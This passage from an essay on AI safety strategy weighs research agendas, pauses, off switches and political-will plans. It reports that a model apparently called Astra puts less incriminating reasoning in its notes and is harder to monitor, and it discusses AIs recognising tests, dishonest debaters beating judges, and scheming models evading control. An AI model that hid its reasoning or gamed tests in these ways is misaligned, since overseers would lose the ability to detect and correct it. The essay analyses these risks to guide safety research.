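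One remedy is to make tests more like real work, as OpenAI did by replaying its employees' coding tasks. When another model was shown a real record and Astra's replay and tried to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Astra also reasoned about grading and monitoring about as often in the replays as in real use. Replays are therefore harder to recognise than most tests, but they cover only situations that have already arisen, and no employee has yet given an AI a realistic chance to seize power.

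### When the notes reveal less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakens some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks from the models' notes, and Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in serious flags could therefore come from less revealing notes. Such notes don't explain why Astra left the decoy systems alone, because that result depended on its actions.

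Monitoring an AI's actions can replace some of the lost information. OpenAI thinks many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the notes. But people would still need some view of an AI's reasoning to tell deliberately poor safety research from honest mistakes.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much control over its notes. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew markedly during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't reward or penalise the notes directly. If later generations show similar declines, it expects soon to be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

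According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's "looped transformer" design until nobody can follow an AI's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI is confident that the design isn't what gave Astra more control over its notes. Whatever the cause, if notes are becoming less informative, research that relies on them is worth more now than it will be in a few years.

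### Adversaria and Basinland

Researchers can also study the alignment problem itself, without relying on how one model behaves in a test. In October 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of AISI, gave a talk describing two extreme pictures of the problem. Edmund Lau wrote up the talk as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable AIs that exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so safeguards have to withstand the worst an AI smarter than people could do. Partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence.

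In Basinland, alignment is hard, but developers don't face an opponent. Training is like a ball rolling into one of many valleys. If developers can get an AI close enough to good behaviour, automated methods and other AIs can bring it the rest of the way. Small errors are tolerable, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

Evidence for Adversaria raises the chance of a hard world, because it makes misalignment more likely. But Adversaria and Basinland aren't the same as hard and easy worlds, since both leave open whether AI becomes capable of takeover. Basinland also isn't safe, because developers could still miss the right valley.

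Irving borrowed the approach from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which mathematical problems are hard to solve. Secure encryption is impossible in some of them, while in another, strangers can exchange secrets over a public channel. Impagliazzo's purpose was to show which unanswered questions mattered most. For alignment, Lau's write-up proposes three candidates:

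- Which kinds of training make a capable AI's alignment robust, and which leave it fragile?
- When an AI is under pressure to perform in real use, what happens to the gaps in what its developers specified?
- Can people find methods of oversight that keep working beyond human-level intelligence?

The write-up accepts that no single answer may settle the matter yet, and considers it valuable to make the questions sharper.

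An experiment by Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, shows what evidence on the third question could look like. She had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop all but one, which was to make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. Irving says researchers still have no good solution. If no set of rules can fix this, debate between AIs may not be a reliable way to supervise superhuman systems, which would be evidence for Adversaria. Basinland becomes more plausible if researchers find rules that let the honest side win.

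In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving said he takes only a little comfort from today's fairly well-behaved models. He expects a sudden change when AI passes human ability and people can no longer understand what they are rewarding, and no existing data come from beyond that point. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view when the two worked together at OpenAI. He thought that if a model was trained on plenty of good behaviour, that behaviour would carry over as the model grew.

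Irving's distrust comes partly from Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. When his interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better, Irving accepted that they may, but he thinks companies rely on this too heavily.

He has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that looks for other sources of evidence about superhuman AI. One is small experiments designed to reproduce an obstacle researchers expect to meet later. Another is mathematics, in which researchers write down a simplified model of a superhuman AI and ask whether a method of oversight would work on it. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove that any method in use would work. Such work can't show how a real superhuman system will behave,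 but a misaligned AI can't fake its results by recognising that it is being tested.

### Can a ranking survive without reliable probabilities?

All these calculations start from an invented 25% chance of a hard world. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify real figures of this kind well enough for governments to act on them.

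They consider three ways a forecaster could defend a risk estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI progress or governance. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people normally check against a track record.

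A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. So someone could exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record.

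The forecasts also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Even so, the middle half of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, because a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to companies and other private bodies using the forecasts. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to a government deciding whether to halt AI than to a charity choosing between two options, though the charity can still be badly wrong.

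We can choose between agendas without knowing the total risk accurately. If the invented risks were ten times too high in both kinds of world, Y would remove 0.24 points and X 0.15, so Y would still be better. The choice between them depends on how the risk is divided between easy and hard worlds, and Y is better if more than 77% of it is in hard ones. An agenda that removed more risk than X in easy worlds and more than Y in hard ones would be the best choice whatever the probabilities.

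But the share of risk in hard worlds is uncertain. Someone who thinks the chance of a hard world could be anything from 10% to 40% can't rank X and Y, because the ranking changes at 17%. The agendas' effects are guesses too, and Y would fall behind if it removed 9% of the risk in hard worlds instead of 15%. A ranking can hold up against Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism only if the same agenda comes out ahead across the range of figures a reasonable critic might propose. If it doesn't, the calculation can still show which figure most needs better evidence.

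### When waiting costs more than it brings

Gathering evidence doesn't have to delay other work. The funder can pay for Y now and move to X if a good test later points to an easy world. Waiting makes sense only if switching would be expensive and a useful answer is likely to arrive soon.

Delay is also likely to do the most damage in hard worlds, where rapid progress may leave little time. Suppose waiting halves what Y can achieve but doesn't affect X. If the funder then knows for certain which kind of world this is, it removes 2.7 points of risk, slightly more than the 2.4 from starting Y at once. If the funder has only the result of a test that comes back reassuring in 95% of easy worlds and 30% of hard ones, it removes about 2.3 points, slightly less than if it had started Y at once.

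Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If so, a one-year study might still change what researchers do, but a funder who waits to see how superhuman models behave will find out too late to use the answer.

Waiting works differently for companies deciding whether to build or release a more powerful model, because their delay postpones the danger. Asked in an interview when AI development should slow down, Irving answered "Now." He thinks the world is already too close to superintelligence for anyone to try to calculate the ideal moment. He thinks it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but guesses that an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

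A pause has downsides, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on what researchers learn during it. Suppose the government in the invented example could pause AI development temporarily, with downsides as bad as 5 points of risk, and then decide whether to halt it for good. If the government learned for certain during the pause which kind of world this was, that knowledge would be worth 8.5 points, which would outweigh the downsides. If researchers only ran the weakest test, the result would be worth 0.7 points, and the pause would need some other justification.

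## How should a research field divide its effort?

A researcher can spend a whole career on one agenda, because one person hardly changes how crowded it is. But if a field of several hundred people all chose the same agenda, they would run short of good projects. The first ten people would take the most promising ideas, leaving less promising ones for those who joined later. So in the invented example, a field may do best to fund both agendas X and Y, even though giving the whole budget to Y would remove more risk than giving it all to X.

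### The allocation rule

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of an agenda's resources adds the same benefit. Let the weight w measure how large that benefit is, and let s be the agenda's share of the field's total effort. The field should then choose the shares that maximise:

Σ w × ln(s)

One more unit of effort on an agenda is worth w/s. If this figure is higher for one agenda than for another, the field can gain by moving some effort towards it. When w/s is the same everywhere, no move helps. That happens when each share is proportional to the agenda's weight:

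s = w / Σw

In the invented example, Y removes 2.4 percentage points of risk with full funding and X removes 1.5. If the field divides its effort in proportion to those figures, Y should get 62% (2.4/3.9) and X should get 38%.

The split depends on how fast returns diminish. If they don't diminish at all, Y should get everything. If the benefit grows with the square root of funding, which may be closer to the truth in a young field, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. Y then gets 72% and X 28%, which removes 2.83 points of risk in total, compared with 2.76 for an even split and 2.40 for spending everything on Y. So a field loses little by getting the shares slightly wrong, but much more by leaving out a useful agenda.

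Diminishing returns also make it easier to act on uncertain probabilities. An estimated 10% to 40% chance of a hard world was too imprecise to decide between X and Y, but a field can fund both. With logarithmic returns, Y's share would range from 35% to 76%, so giving each agenda about half would be reasonable throughout that range, unless one of them needs more than half to achieve anything.

Individuals can apply the same rule by looking at what everyone else is working on. If the field put 90% of its effort into X and 10% into Y, one more unit of effort would do about 14 times as much good in Y as in X. With 80% in Y and 20% in X, it would do two and a half times as much good in X. So a researcher who thinks hard worlds matter most might still do more good by working on easy ones if those are neglected. If the shares are already about right, every agenda offers a newcomer roughly the same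 return, so people should choose the work they are best at.

### Agendas that fail together

A field can have many agendas and still depend on a single assumption. Suppose it has four, each with a 30% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

If four research agendas each have a 30% chance of working, but they all work in the same worlds, the chance that at least one works is still 30%.

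A funder needs to know in which worlds each agenda fails, which a list of success rates doesn't show. Suppose easy worlds have a 75% probability, and a field has four agendas that work only in those worlds, where each has an independent 40% chance of success. Each agenda then has a 30% chance overall. The field can add a fifth agenda of the same kind, or one that has a 20% chance of working in hard worlds and none in easy ones. The hard-world agenda looks much worse, because its overall chance of success is only 5%.

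But the fifth easy-world agenda matters only if the other four have failed, and there isn't much risk in easy worlds. If an agenda that works removes all the risk, the fifth easy-world agenda would remove about 0.16 points, while the hard-world agenda would remove 3.2 points, about twenty times as much.

Real agendas share assumptions. The annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, by the research consultancy Arb Research, describes how each agenda is supposed to help. On the review's website, *Inference-time* (2025) covers methods that steer a model's internal activity while it runs. *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a technique in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general.

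The techniques have little in common, but the reviewers give the same list of assumptions for both. The list includes these:

- Dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
- An AI can't deceive people well without practice.
- AI learns concepts that are roughly like human ones.
- Training an AI to do what people want also stops it doing what they don't want.

Both techniques might fail together if an AI could deceive people well at the first attempt. Arb Research says these assumptions underlie a family of methods called iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model until it behaves well. It estimates that more than 500 people work on such methods, mostly at AI companies.

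Unlike iterative alignment, monitoring an AI's written notes depends on the notes continuing to reflect its reasoning. Monitoring could therefore still work in some worlds where iterative alignment fails. But if a well-behaved AI stopped writing useful notes, for example, monitoring could fail even though iterative alignment had worked.

Agendas meant for harder worlds can also share a weakness. The 2025 review lists 14 agendas that study the inside of a model, and they account for about a quarter of the papers and posts it counts. Researchers on another listed agenda, High-Actuation Spaces, warn that most of this work assumes AI will keep running on the same kind of computation. If AI moved to a very different design, perhaps one more like a brain, many of the tools might stop working at the same time.

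Overlap can be useful when an approach is sound but difficult, because several teams have a better chance of success than one. Extra teams protect against bad luck and poor execution, but they don't help if the approach rests on a false assumption.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends comparing whole strategies by the number of conditions each needs. It discusses a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that describes four possible futures and what would have to happen for each to go well. Barnett and Scher prefer a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. According to the post, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed.

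The probabilities of a plan's conditions matter more than their number, though counting them is a useful start. A plan that needs one condition with a 10% chance is worse than a plan that needs three conditions with a 60% chance each, because there is a 22% chance that all three are met even if they are independent. A field should also check whether its plans need the same condition, since five strategies that all require governments to cooperate will all fail if governments don't.

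### What researchers work on now

The website Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety labels most agendas in the 2025 review by "target case", which is roughly how badly things could turn out with the agenda still expected to help. Average-case agendas include character training and attacks on current models to find their faults. Worst-case agendas include control, debate between AIs, and mathematical theories of agents. The totals are as follows:

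| Target case | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share of labelled papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | 327 | 49% |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 166 | 25% |
| Worst | 18 | 175 | 26% |
| No label | 12 | 104 | – |

About half of the labelled output is for worlds worse than average, which counts against the idea that the field works only on easy problems. But the output within each group is uneven. Three agendas account for 135 of the 327 average-case items: attacking models to find faults, testing their capabilities, and breaking their internal activity into simpler parts. Among the worst-case agendas, reverse engineering of neural networks has 33 items, while six theoretical agendas have 45 in total.

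Staff may be less evenly divided than papers. The reviewers estimate staff ranges for 16 of the 18 worst-case agendas. These add up to between about 230 and 700 full-time workers, though the same person can be counted under more than one agenda. Iterative alignment alone has more than 500. The range for the worst-case agendas is too wide to check whether the field is close to the best split.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) takes 13 core problems from a list by David Dalrymple and counts how many research agendas might help with each. It lists 29 agendas for the problem that an AI's goals may not carry over to new situations, 26 for an AI fooling its human supervisors, and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. Only six address an AI's reasons to resist correction, and three address the danger that somebody else will release an unsafe superintelligence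 first. None address the possibility that a plan to prevent catastrophe would be too complicated for people to understand.

Counting the agendas that address each problem is a better guide to correlated failure than counting agendas in total, because it shows where many projects are trying to solve the same problem and where none are. However, an agenda can appear under several problems, some problems may need more people than others, and the count doesn't measure progress.

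All these figures are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and assigned the target cases by best guess. A reader from the research company AE Studio complained that the company's entry linked to real work under invented titles and listed a critique that didn't seem to exist. The review also left out policy, strategy, misuse, and most work on slowing AI development, so the low count for unsafe competitors partly reflects the review's scope.

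Researchers can disagree with the labels too. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the head of a small theoretical project objected to the label "worst-case" and asked for "pessimistic-case" instead, and the reviewers made the change. In the 2025 data he appears under a broader agenda, agent foundations, which is labeled worst-case. If the two labels are hard to tell apart, comparing average-case work with everything else is safer.

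Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether the field has the right balance. A method is labeled worst-case because of what researchers hope it can withstand, whether or not it works. The labels also give little information about how capable AI will be, so average-case and worst-case agendas don't correspond exactly to agendas for easy and hard worlds. Counting papers is also a poor measure of effort, because a paper may take one person a week or twenty people a year, and computing budgets aren't published.

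### One company's portfolio

Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety described a portfolio meant to cover optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. *Putting up Bumpers*, a more recent plan, gives some idea of how the company has put this into practice. It describes an approach that had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research by 2025, when the company was hiring for several teams, two of them new.

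The name comes from the bumpers that keep a badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and then examine it with many methods in parallel, such as reading its internal activity and using prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for a rough cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again. Anthropic would stop when the model appeared to be well aligned. If attempts kept failing in the same way, it would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem achievable.

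The approach depends on two hypotheses, which Anthropic doesn't claim to be certain of. One is that the warning signs will probably disappear after a fairly small number of attempts. The other is that a model without warning signs is very likely to be aligned.

The plan gives the company something to do in both optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, but it is weakest if a misaligned AI can pass every test. The developers would then stop too early and never reach the stage of explaining why alignment had failed.

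Anthropic describes several scenarios that still influence its research, but doesn't say how much money or time each one gets. A company could also balance its safety research across scenarios while spending far more on making AI powerful than on making it safe.

### Slowing development

Some measures help in hard worlds but have downsides in easy ones. The main example is slowing AI development, which gives researchers more time but delays new medicines, cheaper goods and other benefits.

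Suppose a delay in the invented example would remove a quarter of the risk in hard worlds, reducing the total risk by 4 percentage points. If the loss of benefits were as bad as 3 points of risk, the delay would be worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the chance of a hard world fell below about 19%. So two people could agree about everything a delay would do and still disagree about whether to have one, because one thinks a hard world is 25% likely and the other thinks 15%.

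*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* argues that strategies that are necessary if alignment is easy can be disastrous if it is hard. For example, a careful developer might do well to move quickly and stay ahead of careless ones if alignment is easy, but the same speed could lead to catastrophe if it is hard. It also suggests that if alignment is very hard, thorough testing of the most advanced systems could show this and build support for stopping.

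Safety research can also have mixed effects. One reader of the 2025 review thinks that control methods make catastrophe more likely, because they prevent small accidents that would warn people. A reader of the 2024 review disagrees, arguing that control widens the safety margin and gives people a chance to catch a scheming AI early. Which effect is larger depends on whether people would notice and act on an attempt that control had stopped. If they would, control could warn them without an accident having to happen first.

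MIRI is the best-known organisation to have moved its effort from alignment research to slowing AI down. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better and could keep them away from reckless or malicious users.

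MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In 2020 it had concluded that its main research effort, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 later turned out to be more capable than some of its staff had expected. Meanwhile, the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs and drew more traffic than any other page on the magazine's site for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

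MIRI still considered policy very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. This is a sound way to choose between plans, but the conclusion depends on MIRI's pessimism about technical work. Someone who thinks current methods are likely to succeed would have much less reason to prioritize policy.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the decision. They accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought its strength was research. They wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected that over the following one to three years, influencing AI companies would achieve more than new laws. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. If so, MIRI's policy work would weaken the field's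 technical research.

The two kinds of work can also support each other, since a halt achieves little unless researchers use the time, and they may not finish their work without it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They would use the halt to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds onto computers, and leave alignment to those people. Another reader suggested training researchers in intelligence enhancement before any halt, in case it turned out to be short. The same applies to alignment research. If training takes three years, researchers who start it when a five-year pause begins will have only two years left to work.

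### The case against slowing down

MIRI says that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, so its disagreement with opponents of a halt is partly about timing. It also accepts that regulators might find it hard to tell when it is safe to continue. A temporary halt could become permanent because no official wants to take responsibility for ending it.

A halt that covers only some developers could make things worse. If a careful company slows down alone, a careless rival may overtake it, and the careful company would lose the lead it could have used for safety work later. A ban on large training runs might also leave people free to develop better chips and more efficient training methods. Progress could then be faster once the ban ended, leaving developers less time to react.

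Enforcement also has drawbacks. Governments would need to know where the most powerful chips are and what people use them for. In easy worlds, this surveillance would bring little benefit, and a government that controlled AI could use it to entrench its power.

MIRI researchers have since drafted an international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They also say that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

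If governments won't agree to a halt, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Governments could then wait for evidence of a hard world before delaying AI, and avoid most of the downsides of delay in easy worlds. Whether this is better than delaying immediately depends on how good the evidence is.

The tests from the previous section can show the difference. We ignore the cost of building the switch and assume that governments impose the delay only after an alarming result. The weakest test gives an alarm in 20% of hard worlds and a better test does so in 70%. Both give an alarm in 5% of easy worlds.

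| Invented example: when governments delay AI | Risk removed | Cost of the delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |
| After an alarm from the weakest test | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| After an alarm from the better test | 2.8 points | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |

With the weakest test, governments do better to delay AI immediately than to wait for an alarm, because the test would miss most hard worlds. With the better test, an off switch gains more than twice as much as an immediate delay. Research on detecting misalignment therefore makes an off switch more valuable, so a field that wants governments to have one should also fund better tests. This assumes that an alarm comes early enough for governments to act and that they use the switch.

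### Plans for different amounts of political will

A field also has to decide how much help to expect from governments and companies. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out plans that require less and less political will:

| Greenblatt's plan | Who makes time for safety | How much |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
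| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using its lead over its rivals | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that otherwise does little | Very little, with limited computing power |

Under Plan A, developers would build more powerful AI slowly while the world invested heavily in safety. Under Plan C, an AI company would try to hand safety work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement was makeshift. Greenblatt also considers Plan E, for a world with less political will than Plan D requires. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% with the most political will to 75% with the least.

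If those figures are right, political will matters a great deal. Moving 1 percentage point of probability from the worst situation to the best would reduce the overall risk by 0.68 points, and moving 3.5 points would achieve about as much as agenda Y does in the invented example. But the figures are one person's judgement, and they don't measure how much effort it would take to change what governments do.

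Greenblatt concentrates on Plans C and D, in which safety researchers can't expect much help. This makes sense if he thinks such situations are likely. Work on these plans may also be more neglected, because a world that adopted Plan A would put far more people and money into safety than the field has today. But preparing only for Plans C and D could leave governments without a workable proposal if they suddenly became willing to act.

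Political will and the difficulty of alignment can vary separately, so a complete portfolio would have to cover every combination of the two. The field is too small to have a separate agenda for each. This favours work that helps in many of these combinations, such as developing better methods for detecting misalignment. A small team could use these methods to choose a safer model, and governments could use them to decide when to end a pause.

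In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published a detailed proposal also called Plan A. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* names Greenblatt among the people behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the proposal as the best course the group could devise, not a prediction. The plan starts in a world heading for a poorly controlled leap in AI capability and assumes that the United States then acts with more foresight and determination than usual.

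The proposal centres on a US-China agreement that each side could verify. Its first principle is to buy time by prohibiting very rapid gains in AI capability. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for people to keep up.

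Kokotajlo also worries that one to three companies could take over most jobs and choose the values of their AIs in private. Extra time to deal with this could be useful even if alignment were easy. In the invented example, if this benefit were worth 1 point of risk, the delay's net harm would fall from 3 points to 2, and the delay would be worthwhile at a 13% chance of a hard world instead of 19%. But the agreement itself would have to avoid giving the two governments too much power.

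Plans for a single company are at the other end of the range. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce the risk of takeover by AI or by people. It includes rules of thumb for dividing Magma's resources between safety goals as AI becomes more capable. Under the plan, Magma might have to do dangerous things to reduce the risk. The plan doesn't apply directly to governments, charities or outside researchers.

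The field also has to start some work long before anyone needs it. Governments can't negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it in the few months of lead that a company has under Plan C, and new researchers take years to train. Other work is better left until later, because it depends on models that don't exist yet or because AI systems may soon do it more cheaply. A field could therefore reasonably put more effort into treaties and training now than it would over the long run, and move people to work on new models as they arrive.
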